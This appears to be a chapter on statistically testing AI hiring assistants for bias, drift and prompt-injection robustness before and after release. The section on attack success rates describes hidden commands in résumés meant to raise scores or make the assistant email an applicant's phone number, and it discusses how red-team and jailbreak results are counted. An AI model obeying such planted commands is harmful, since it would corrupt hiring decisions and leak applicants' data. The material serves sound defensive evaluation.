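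Bommasani and colleagues use the milder *Benjamini–Hochberg correction*, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. It works on *p-values*. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference. The employer sorts its p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% × 1/m, the second with 5% × 2/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. It then finds the last p-value that is within its limit and flags that one and every smaller one. For five jobs, the result might look like this:

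| Job | p-value | Limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.004 | 0.01 | yes |
| Driver | 0.015 | 0.02 | yes |
| Clerk | 0.028 | 0.03 | yes |
| Engineer | 0.045 | 0.04 | no |
| Cook | 0.300 | 0.05 | no |

Without correction the employer would flag four jobs, and with Bonferroni only the nursing job. In the hiring records that Bommasani and colleagues studied, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction cut the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. They add that the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement, since a regulator can investigate the employers whose positions show a disparity. Before release, an unnecessary second look at the engineering job takes little effort, so the employer would do better to collect more data on it than to take the corrected result as proof that there is no disparity.

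Small tests and many comparisons often occur together. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether language-model agents discriminate, reports 34 impact ratios, one of them below 0.8. That ratio, 0.774, came from a hiring test in which Anthropic's Sonnet model selected 50.0% of candidates with names coded as white and male and 64.6% of those with names coded as Black and female. The difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the test used only 24 invented profiles, so *AgentFairBench* treats the result as grounds for screening and not as a finding about any system in use.

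### The population stability index

To measure drift, the employer first sets a baseline by taking the assistant's scores for 1,000 applicants in spring and choosing three cut-off points that divide them into four bands of 250. In autumn it sorts new applicants' scores into the same bands. The *population stability index* (PSI), a measure popular in credit scoring, compares each band's expected share of applicants, e, based on the spring scores, with its actual share in autumn, a. The PSI is the sum of (a − e) × ln(a/e) over all the bands, where ln is the natural logarithm.

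| Score band | Spring share (e) | Autumn share (a) | (a − e) × ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.051 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Highest | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.034 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.085 |

A band adds to the index whether its share rises or falls, because a − e and ln(a/e) always have the same sign. The total is zero only if every share stays the same.

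An index of 0.085 counts as little or no change under the usual rules of thumb, but these conventions differ. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives Lewis's version, in which values below 0.1 mean no substantial change and values of 0.25 or more mean a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper limit at 0.2. An index of 0.22 would therefore be a small change by Lewis's rule and a significant change by *Metric Hub*'s.

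Neither rule accounts for the number of applicants. The 2023 review cites Yurdakul and Naranjo's result that the index value needed for statistical significance depends on the sample size and the number of bands. With four bands and 100 applicants in each season, chance alone would push the index above about 0.16 in 5% of comparisons, so it could easily produce a value of 0.085. With 1,000 applicants in each season, that threshold falls to about 0.016, and 0.085 is very strong evidence that the scores have changed. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives a standard error for the index, which lets analysts test for drift with a known rate of false alarms.

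The same percentage-point increase adds more to the index in a small band than in a large one. If applicants with foreign degrees go from 1% to 5% of the total, that band adds 0.064, while a band that grows from 30% to 34% adds only 0.005. If nobody in spring had a foreign degree and somebody in autumn does, the index is infinite. The employer can merge small bands or use the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a related measure with an upper limit, though according to the 2025 framework it is less sensitive to change.

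Statisticians also use *two-sample tests* to check whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. In the example, 25% of spring scores and 15% of autumn scores are in the lowest band, a gap of ten percentage points. Chance could plausibly produce a gap that large between two samples of 100 (the limit is about 19 points), but not between two samples of 1,000 (about 6 points). Whole résumés don't reduce to one number, so the employer can instead train a second program to tell spring résumés from autumn ones. If the program does clearly better than guessing on résumés it wasn't trained on, the two sets differ.

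When the employer rescores its fixed set of résumés to check whether the model itself has changed, it should compare each résumé's new score with its earlier one. If 50 candidates fall from the highest band to the lowest and 50 others move the opposite way, every band keeps its share and the index is zero, even though the model now scores 100 people very differently.

### What labelled data adds

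The index can also stay at zero when the assistant scores every résumé exactly as before but the right answers have changed. Suppose the employer reorganises a department, and the job now needs skills that the old job description did not mention. The same kinds of people apply, and a quarter of them still land in each score band. Experienced recruiters then judge who is qualified for the job as it now stands:

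| Score band | Share of applicants, before and after | Qualified before | Qualified after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 40% |
| Third | 25% | 60% | 40% |
| Highest | 25% | 80% | 60% |

The assistant shortlists the top two bands. It used to shortlist 500 of 1,000 applicants, and 350 of those were qualified. It still shortlists 500, but only 250 of them are qualified, so its positive predictive value has fallen from 0.70 to 0.50. Its false negative rate has risen from 22% to 38%. The PSI has stayed at zero.

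The employer can detect the change without labelling all 1,000 applications. If recruiters assess 100 shortlisted candidates from each period and find 70 qualified in the first and 50 in the second, the z-test gives −2.9. This sample shows only the fall in positive predictive value. To estimate false negatives, recruiters must also assess some applicants the assistant rejected. Employers rarely do this because they learn how well someone works only after hiring them.

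A high index does not prove harm either, since covariate shift, such as an influx of strong candidates, can raise it without making the assistant less accurate. The index gives the employer a cheap way to decide when to pay for labels, but a low index is no reason to stop labelling altogether.

### Two meanings of attack success rate

For prompt injection, the employer writes 50 test scenarios, each with one attacker's goal, such as raising a candidate's score or getting another applicant's telephone number sent out by email. Testers make 20 attempts at each scenario. Of the 1,000 attempts, 30 succeed, spread across six scenarios. A supplier could truthfully advertise an attack success rate of either 3%, counting attempts, or 12%, counting scenarios with at least one success.

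Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how such choices distort comparisons. Their examples are jailbreaks, but the arithmetic is the same. In one published comparison, researchers reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival method. They had collected 392 responses per goal with their own method and judged the most promising one, but had collected only one response per goal with the rival method.

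A small chance of success on each attempt becomes a large chance of at least one success over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. When p is 1%, it is about 87% for 200 attempts and about 98% for 392.

The formula needs a separate p for each scenario because the same average can come from very different risks. Suppose an attack's average success rate over 100 scenarios is 1%. If the rate is 1% in every scenario, an attacker who makes 200 attempts at each will probably succeed in about 87. If the attack always works in one scenario and never works in the other 99, the average is still 1%, but the attacker succeeds in only one. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in two older Llama 2 models. At most settings, making the models' answers more random hardly changed the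 average success rate of a single try, which stayed near 20%. But it gave more prompts a small chance of success, so a larger share succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

Somebody, or some program, also has to decide whether an attack worked. If the true rate is α, the expected measured rate is:

measured rate = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

Suppose the program that judges the employer's tests correctly identifies 90% of successful attacks and wrongly reports 2% of failed attacks as successes. If 1% of attacks truly succeed, the measured success rate will be 2.9%, and most of the reported successes will be false. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system.

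The employer can avoid much of this trouble by checking the assistant's actions instead of its wording. The email log records whether the assistant sent the telephone number. If a hidden command is meant to raise a résumé's score, testers can score the same résumé repeatedly with and without the command, and count the attack as successful only if the score rises by more than its normal variation between runs.

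### What no successes in 300 attempts can show

Suppose the employer improves its defences, and 300 new attacks all fail. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of 300 independent failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1%. The *rule of three* approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that an upper bound of 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a successful attack. An upper bound of 1% is not very reassuring, because at that rate an attacker would probably succeed at least once in 200 independent attempts.

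Even this bound assumes that the 300 attacks are independent. Testers often write a few templates and vary the wording, so a defence that stops one version is likely to stop others in the same family. The usual correction divides the number of attacks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attacks in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 30 families of ten attacks and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 attacks count as about 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1.9%. Kaur considers this use of the correction a rough approximation, but clustering always makes a test in which no attack succeeds weaker evidence of safety.

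In adaptive testing, attempts are even less independent. Kaur argues that an expert who makes 100 attempts, each informed by the last, has run only one trial, and that a new trial requires a fresh start with a different tester or random seed. Five failed campaigns then leave an upper bound of 45% on the share of such campaigns that would succeed. Even one failed campaign can be strong evidence of safety, however, if the campaign is good. If it would break 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of safe ones, its failure multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine, raising a 50% chance to 90%. If it would break 90% of both, its failure provides no information. To find out how capable the testers are, the employer can have them attack a copy of the assistant with its defences removed. If they fail there too, their failure against the real assistant is little evidence that it is safe.

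The sample must also represent future attacks, which is the weakest assumption when there is an adversary. A clean test gives a bound only for the kinds of attack it includes. Kaur shows that it gives no bound on what happens after release without a further assumption linking the test to real use. For example, an assistant that resists every English command in the test might still obey one in Welsh. Kaur also found that two popular sets of harmful prompts looked quite unlike 9,089 real user queries. This doesn't show how closely those sets resemble real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

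The repeated-attempt formula has the same weakness and can overestimate or underestimate the risk. An attacker who sends the same useless command 200 times has much less than an 87% chance of success, while one who learns from each failure may have a higher chance.

### Setting a threshold

Many thresholds are conventions, including the four-fifths rule, the PSI limits and the 5% significance level. Kaur instead derives a threshold from how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose the employer thinks that releasing an unsafe assistant would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. It regards an attack success rate of 1% as unsafe and 0.5% as acceptable, and before testing it considers the two equally likely. It should release the assistant only if the test results make the acceptable rate at least 100 times as likely as the unsafe one. The 300 clean trials make it only about 4.5 times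 as likely. To reach 100 times, the employer would need 915 clean trials, or 9,204 if the two rates were 0.1% and 0.05%.

The harm depends on what an attack can achieve. If one résumé in a thousand contains a command, 5,000 applications a year will include about five attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is about 5%. The employer might accept that risk for an assistant without the email tool, but should set a much stricter limit for one with it, partly because the greater potential gain may attract someone willing to try hundreds of times.

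A threshold also needs a rule for inconclusive results. If the employer releases the assistant unless a bias test finds a significant difference, it has an incentive to run a small test, such as the pilot of 100 applications, which would pass. The employer could instead require evidence that the true impact ratio is above 0.8. With selection rates of 60% and 54%, an observed ratio of 0.9, this would take about 300 applicants from each group. Small employers may not have that many, and would have to use evidence from similar employers or start with a limited release.

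Passing is even weaker evidence if the employer has made several attempts. Suppose its developers write five versions of the system prompt, each with a true impact ratio of 0.75, and test each on a fresh sample of 400 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Each version has about a 29% chance of scoring 0.8 or more by luck. The chance that at least one of the five will pass is about 82%, by the same formula that applies to a persistent attacker. The developers would need to retest the winning version on new applications before putting much trust in its score.

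## Bias experiments: changing only the applicant's identity

Suppose the employer runs its assistant on past applications and finds an impact ratio of 0.75 for women. That ratio could arise because the women in the archive had less relevant experience, or because the assistant scored them lower for being women. A correspondence test separates the two explanations by giving the assistant the same application twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's.

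Social scientists developed the method to study human employers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives the gap as about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found a gap of roughly two percentage points.

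Language models are easier to test for bias than employers because a model can process the same résumé under each name in a fresh session, with no record of the other version. Sending both versions to one recruiter would reveal the experiment.

### Running the test before release

The employer should start with real applications for the jobs it fills. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used applications for teaching posts. They removed names, pronouns and titles, along with details that could contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. They then made a version of each application for every group, using twenty full names per group so that the result would not depend on one name.

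The next step is to check that the model recognises the identity each application is meant to signal. Gaebler and colleagues separately asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. The employer can then run every version through the complete assistant, with the system prompt, job description and cut-off score it plans to use.

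Suppose it does this with 400 résumés, and the assistant shortlists 228 of the male versions and 214 of the female ones. The two-proportion z-test gives only 1.0, but that test treats the 800 versions as unrelated applicants. In fact the assistant made the same decision on both versions of 370 résumés. Of the other 30, it shortlisted only the male version in 22 cases and only the female version in 8. *McNemar's test*, which Gao and colleagues use, looks only at these split decisions:

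χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

With b = 22 and c = 8, the result is 5.6, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because differences in qualifications cancel out. Random variation between runs also produces split decisions, but these should fall equally in both directions.

### Checking that the test can detect bias

If the test finds no difference, the assistant may be fair or the test may be too weak. To help tell which, testers can use a *positive control*, a case in which they already know there is a difference to find. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of résumé evaluation by three current models, used one to confirm that the models responded to real differences in candidates' quality. Without such a check, a model that gave every résumé the same score would look fair.

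The audit then added conditions meant to provoke bias, including weaker candidates, a looser prompt and the "culture fit" language that employers often use. Race and gender effects stayed very small throughout. The models preferred candidates who seemed more experienced, which looked like age bias, but most of this preference came from the way the résumés were built. One model, whose developer publishes its parameters for anyone to run, also reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status.

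A control based on quality shows that a model can tell strong candidates from weak ones, but not how small a bias the test could detect. To measure that, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, planted disparities of known size in models' rankings of emergency patients. Their analysis estimated a planted gap of 0.50 rank positions as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It could not distinguish planted gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 from zero.

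The employer can do the same with saved results. Suppose the assistant treats men and women alike, and its 30 split decisions divide 15 to 15. The employer picks eight résumés that the assistant shortlisted in both versions and changes the female result to a rejection, which creates a gap of two percentage points. The split is now 23 to 15, and McNemar's test statistic is 1.3, too low to detect the gap. If the employer changes 20 results instead, the gap is five points, the split is 35 to 15 and the statistic is 7.2, high enough to detect it. A test on 400 résumés can therefore catch a five-point gap but may well miss a two-point gap, which is about the size that Kline, Rose and Walters found among human employers.

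### Two million hiring decisions

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidate profiles from public data on skills, education and experience, and turned them into résumés. Each résumé had eight versions, one for every combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not. A block of text near the top stated the candidate's identity. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates, or about two million across all the models.

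The two candidates in a pair had different qualifications as well as different identities, so Wang and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects. It treats the log odds of choosing candidate i over candidate j as a weighted sum of the differences between them:

log(Pᵢ/Pⱼ) = β₁ × (difference in gender) + β₂ × (difference in education) + …

In the 20 *instruction-tuned* models, which had been through post-training, the weight for being female was 0.119. Since e^0.119 is 1.13, a model would choose a woman 13% more often than an otherwise identical man, or about 53 times in 100 against his 47. An extra year of education had about the same effect. The table compares the models with human employers, using a meta-analysis of 169 correspondence experiments from 2005 to 2020.

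| Candidate | Instruction-tuned models | Split against an otherwise identical rival | Human employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 13% more often | 53 to 47 | 4% more positive responses |
| Black | 8% more often | 52 to 48 | 32% fewer |
| Disabled | 6% less often | 48 to 52 | 41% fewer |

All 20 models favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. The models differed on disability, with some favouring disabled candidates, so an employer can't assume that the average disability penalty applies to the model it uses. The penalty was larger for candidates without work experience, about 11% compared with 7% for the rest, so an employer filling entry-level jobs should test résumés without work experience separately.

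The table's comparison with human employers is inexact. The employers in those experiments thought the applications were real, while the models had to choose between two candidates whose race and disability status were shown. The gap between models and employers is also much smaller if the Fortune 500 experiment is the benchmark, since it implies that Black applicants got only about 9% fewer callbacks than white applicants. The models still tend to favour Black applicants.

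### How much comes from post-training

Wang and colleagues also tested nine *pre-trained* models, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been through post-training. They compared these with the ten instruction-tuned models built from them, two of which shared a pre-trained model. Post-training raised the weight for being female from 0.026 to 0.126 and the weight for being Black from 0.019 to 0.096. The weight for disability went from −0.035 to −0.087. On these figures, post-training accounts for about four fifths of the advantage for women and Black candidates and three fifths of the disability penalty.

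However, the pre-trained models hardly responded to anything in the résumés and chose almost at random. Post-training also made the weights on qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. Being female was worth about as much as 1.2 years of education in the pre-trained models and 1.3 years after post-training, while the disability penalty fell from 1.6 years to 0.9. Much of the increase therefore came from models learning to choose between candidates at all. This doesn't help rejected applicants, because employers use the instruction-tuned versions, but it weakens the idea that developers mainly taught the models to give weight to identity.

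Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the disability penalty in the training data of Olmo-3, the only model family in their sample whose data are fully open. Of its safety examples, 4.6% mentioned disability, 5.8% gender and 5.1% race. Examples with arguments for a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. These gaps are a plausible explanation for the penalty, but the evidence covers only three groups in one model family.

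### Real teaching applications

Gaebler and colleagues studied 801 real applications to a large school district in Texas, each containing a résumé and a transcript of video interview answers. They first calculated impact ratios for GPT-3.5's ratings of the original applications. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants when only the top rating of 5 counted as selection, but worse when a 4 was enough. All these estimates were imprecise, and the applicants may also have differed in ability.

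They then gave eight models the eight synthetic versions of every application, covering four racial groups and two genders. The models rated women moderately higher than men. They generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above White ones, though the gaps were smaller in the two models from the French company Mistral. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* warns that such a pattern may be an overcorrection by developers trying to remove the opposite bias.

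To see whether the result depended on the set-up, Gaebler and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-3.5 with reworded prompts, with résumés alone and with an instruction to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance. The pattern persisted each time, and also when they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

Gao and colleagues found the opposite bias in GPT-3.5 when they asked 14 models whether to advance candidates for entry-level jobs. Across 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5 advanced White names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black ones, and it also favoured men. The 13 newer models showed either no significant racial gap or one that favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues read this as a change between generations of models, but GPT-3.5 was their only model from 2023, and in the Texas test it favoured minority applicants.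 The tasks were very different, since Gao and colleagues used short structured profiles and a yes-or-no answer, while the Texas test used long applications and a five-point scale. OpenAI may also have served the two teams different versions of the model. Whatever the reason for the conflicting results, a model's name is not enough to predict even the direction of its bias.

### Why findings differ

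Some of the disagreement comes from how the experimenter signals identity. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, found that 22 models favoured women when only the name on a CV indicated gender, and more so when the CV stated the candidate's gender. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models using names alone. None of their 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage was significant after correction for multiple tests. Names are the more realistic signal for most employers, because few applicants state their race on a CV.

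The form of the question also affects the result. When the models Rozado tested had to choose between two CVs, with the names swapped on a second run, they picked the woman 56.9% of the time. When they scored the same CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, the difference was negligible. Even a very slight preference can decide a forced choice, but it may not show up on a coarse scale. The employer's assistant scores candidates separately, but the employer then ranks them, so a difference of one point can decide who gets the last interview. The employer should therefore compare who reaches the shortlist as well as the average scores.

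Most of the models Rozado tested also tended to choose the candidate listed first. Vohra and Ravikiran found a similar effect in rankings of four, where being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 positions, at least as much as any demographic difference they measured. An employer that compares candidates side by side should therefore rotate their order.

Ties in side-by-side tests can also be hard to interpret. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four identical applications under different names and allowed ties, the models tied them every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described 89% of these sets as tests of fairness. They said the same about 89% of sets in which only a hobby or neighbourhood varied, so they may have tied the applications simply because the content was identical. When the applications also differed in quality, the models described only 2%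 of sets as fairness tests. Mixed sets like these are a better test because they resemble ordinary work and give the model a reason to rank.

A model can also favour men in one task and women in another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions. The estimates were between 0.98% and 2.82% higher for the male versions than for the female ones. GPT-4o-mini's were $899 higher on average, although it was among the models that chose women more often in Rozado's test. The male and female versions differed in wording as well as in name, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When Keita and colleagues varied the wording and the name separately on 300 résumés, the wording affected salary estimates in every case they tested. The name, together with the title and pronouns,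 had a detectable effect in only half of the cases, where it explained roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

Details of the prompt can bring back a bias that seemed to have gone. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed that instructions not to discriminate almost eliminated racial and gender gaps in simple tests. But when they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Asking the model to reason before answering removed the gap in one set-up, but the gap returned when the prompt also told it to be selective. Asking for reasoning also had a side effect in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), where it made models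 up to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

Added context does not always have this effect. It changed little in the Texas experiment, and culture-fit language produced little bias in *Minimal But Conditional*. But nobody can tell in advance which prompts will matter, so the employer has to test the exact prompt it will use and retest after every edit.

Some apparent bias comes from errors in the test. After Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, applications with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower. Their schedule had accidentally assigned Black names to weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference was 0.01. An employer that creates only some of the possible versions of each résumé should check that every group has the same mix of strong and weak résumés.

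### Loans, housing and medical triage

Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, asked 18 models to rate invented applicants for a loan, a job interview and a rented flat on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, women scored 0.37 to 0.72 points higher than men, and Black applicants scored 0.94 to 1.62 points higher than White ones, but individual models could differ. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, gave Black applicants lower credit ratings than White ones.

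The finding in the title combines differences in education, race and gender. In hiring, White men without degrees scored 3.66 points below Black women with degrees. The separate effects of education (2.13), race (1.14) and gender (0.37) add up to 3.64, so there is little sign of an extra penalty for the combination. More than half of the gap comes from the degree, which an employer may have a legitimate reason to value. Chupilkin collected 17,280 ratings but used only one set of financial or professional circumstances in each setting, so the results may not hold for an applicant with a worse credit score or less experience.

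Using names alone, Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant differences in lending or triage. But their ranking tests in those two fields were less sensitive than their hiring test and could have missed a small penalty.

### What a changed name cannot reveal

A well-run correspondence test shows that the signal caused the difference, because nothing else changed, but the result is narrow. Names also suggest social class, so a gap between two sets of names may not be purely racial. A test that varies only names also can't detect discrimination based on other details. Gaebler and colleagues found that removing names and pronouns hardly changed the impact ratios for their real applicants, and that models could still infer race and gender from what remained. Karvonen and Marks left out names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Several models then favoured candidates linked to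 Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

Reading a model's explanations cannot replace testing. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. They had more success when they located a model's internal patterns associated with race and gender and set them to a neutral midpoint, which kept the gaps below 2.5 percentage points. This requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a hosted model would have to ask the provider to do it.

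Name-swap tests can miss differences in outcomes between groups of real applicants, who differ in many ways at once. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, ran nine general-purpose models on about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs, with names and other personal details masked. The lowest impact ratio between racial groups ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, depending on the model. A name-swap test of the same system would have found no difference, because the models never received the names. The ratios don't show whether the cause was proxies for race or real differences in qualifications. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells a competing product that performed better in the comparison.

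An employer that finds a low impact ratio but no effect of names should therefore vary other details, such as colleges, career breaks and clubs, one at a time. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) takes this approach with subtle sociocultural markers in anonymised résumés. If one of these details lowers scores, the employer still has to decide whether it is relevant to the job. The experiment can't settle that, because the applicants are invented and have no job performance to compare with their scores.

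## Drift experiments: replaying the past and probing hosted models

Drift has not happened yet when the employer decides whether to release a system, so testers use substitutes for observing it. A backtest replays past changes to see how the system would have performed. A provider might also change a hosted model, so the employer records the model's behaviour before release and later checks whether it is still the same. This second method can help the employer discover a change sooner, though it cannot predict one.

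### The temporal drift matrix

The idea that models age is not new. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) cites 2022 work by Vela and colleagues when describing how models in use become less reliable, often without any explicit sign. Also in 2022, Yao and colleagues published Wild-Time, a benchmark that compares a model's performance before and after a dividing date. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) moves that date through the whole record to show whether the amount of decay depends on when training stopped.

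They cut the record into periods and train one model on everything up to the end of the first period, another on everything up to the end of the second, and so on. They then score every model on every period. The results form a *temporal drift matrix*, in which entry (i, j) is the score on period j of the model trained up to period i. An employer that trained its own screening model might get these accuracies:

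| Trained up to | Tested on 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 84% | 80% | 77% | 70% |
| 2023 | 83% | 85% | 81% | 72% |
| 2024 | 83% | 84% | 86% | 76% |
| 2025 | 82% | 83% | 84% | 85% |

The diagonal gives each model's accuracy on held-out cases from the latest period it trained on, which ranges from 84% to 85% and averages 85%. The six entries to the right of the diagonal give accuracy on later periods and average 76%. Holzinger and Colletti call the difference the *decay*, here nine percentage points. The first two models lost only four points in their first year, but the third lost ten, a contrast that a test with one dividing date would hide. Something probably changed in 2025 beyond ordinary ageing.

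### Accurate models that decay quickly

Holzinger and Colletti built such matrices for three tasks. The first was to identify the sex of American high-school seniors from 37,921 yearbook portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. The second was to predict the star rating of an Amazon review from its text, using 300,000 reviews from 2014 to 2023. The third was to sort scientific preprints from 2000 to 2025 into seven subjects. The models ranged from simple networks to *convolutional* networks, which look for small local patterns in an image, and *transformers*, the design behind today's language models. Some were *frozen encoders*, networks that other developers had trained on large collections of images or text. Holzinger and Colletti left these unchanged and trained only a small final layer.

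On the portraits, the models that were most accurate on current data decayed fastest. A large convolutional network scored about 93% on its own period and lost 13.7 points on later years. The smallest simple network lost only 7.1 points, but started at about 69%. The frozen encoders lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points. Holzinger and Colletti attribute the pattern to the details each model relies on. The convolutional networks relied mostly on small areas such as the eyes, which separated male from female portraits very well in one era but less well once hairstyles, clothing and image quality had changed.

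They advise considering the time until the next retraining when choosing a model, not just its current accuracy. That is sensible, but slow decay is a poor reason to choose a model. After losing 13.7 points, the large convolutional network still scored 79% on later years, the best result of all 21 models, while the steady simple network scored 62%. In the review experiments, recurrent networks, which read text word by word, also had the fastest-growing errors but still made smaller errors on later reviews than the frozen encoders did. The leading models lost their advantage only over very long gaps, when every portrait model was close to guessing. An employer that plans to review its system every year should therefore compare models by their scores one year ahead.

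How well a model held up over time also depended on the task. DeBERTa-v3, a frozen encoder, declined least on the reviews but lost 6.5 points on the preprints, where most models lost about three. These comparisons used three to five training runs per model, without formal significance tests, and the model families differed in size as well as design.

### When the past is a poor guide

A backtest is a good forecast only if future changes resemble past ones. On the portraits, models trained up to 1944 lost between 12 and 21 points on later years, depending on the model family. Models trained up to 1978 did between 1 and 6 points better on later years than on 1978 itself, which was evidently a hard year to classify. A forecast based on the first result would have predicted a loss instead of this gain. An employer with four years of applications has far less history to test on, and may have no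 example of the change that matters, such as the arrival of chatbots that write résumés.

Hosted language models are also harder to backtest because their training data may include text from the test period. To backtest its assistant, the employer could write the system prompt and choose the cut-off score using applications from 2023, then test both on applications from 2024 and 2025. But the model may have been trained on text from 2025, including job titles and software that could not have appeared in the training data of a model released in 2023. A similar overlap probably improved the results on preprints, because all the models that Holzinger and Colletti trained on text used the output of RoBERTa, an encoder from 2019 that had learned much of the later vocabulary before the test began. The employer can still use such a backtest to check whether its prompt and cut-off score have become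 less effective. To measure how the model's own performance changes over time, it would need to test a model whose training data end before the test period.

### Pinning a version

The simplest protection against changes by the provider is *version pinning*. The employer's software requests an exact version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, instead of whatever the provider currently offers as GPT-4o. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note that providers typically offer pinned versions, but users have no practical way to verify that these stay the same. The provider may change the hardware or software that runs the model, or compress the model to save money.

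Providers sometimes serve a different model from the one named in the request. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* describes how the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, an entirely different model. The company had announced the change publicly, but software that requested the old model would have kept running on the new one. Providers also retire old versions, so pinning a version usually delays an update rather than preventing it.

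Updates can change a model's behaviour substantially. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had shifted within months. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a reason for continuous monitoring. However, the 2023 study compared explicitly different versions, so it supports retesting after an update but isn't evidence of secret changes.

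### Recording a baseline

The employer needs a record of the model it approved. A position paper, *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, proposes such a record for researchers whose results depend on hosted models. It consists of a small set of test prompts, details of the model and settings, and a script that anyone can rerun. The employer could keep these with its release decision, along with the assistant's original answers.

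Leshin and colleagues built a monitoring system that compares such records automatically. It sends a model a fixed set of 800 short requests and turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Every few hours it repeats the requests and measures how far the new answers lie from the old ones. To judge whether chance could explain the distance, it uses a *permutation test*. It mixes the old and new answers, splits them at random into two groups many times, and counts how often a random split produces a distance at least as large as the real one.

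An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise more than one false alarm a day on average. The system therefore accumulates evidence across tests and reports a change only when the total passes a limit. Leshin and colleagues tested the system on models they ran themselves, changing one thing at a time. It needed only one check to detect a new model family, a new version, a compressed model or a change in the software running the model. It needed 18 hourly checks to detect a small change in *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

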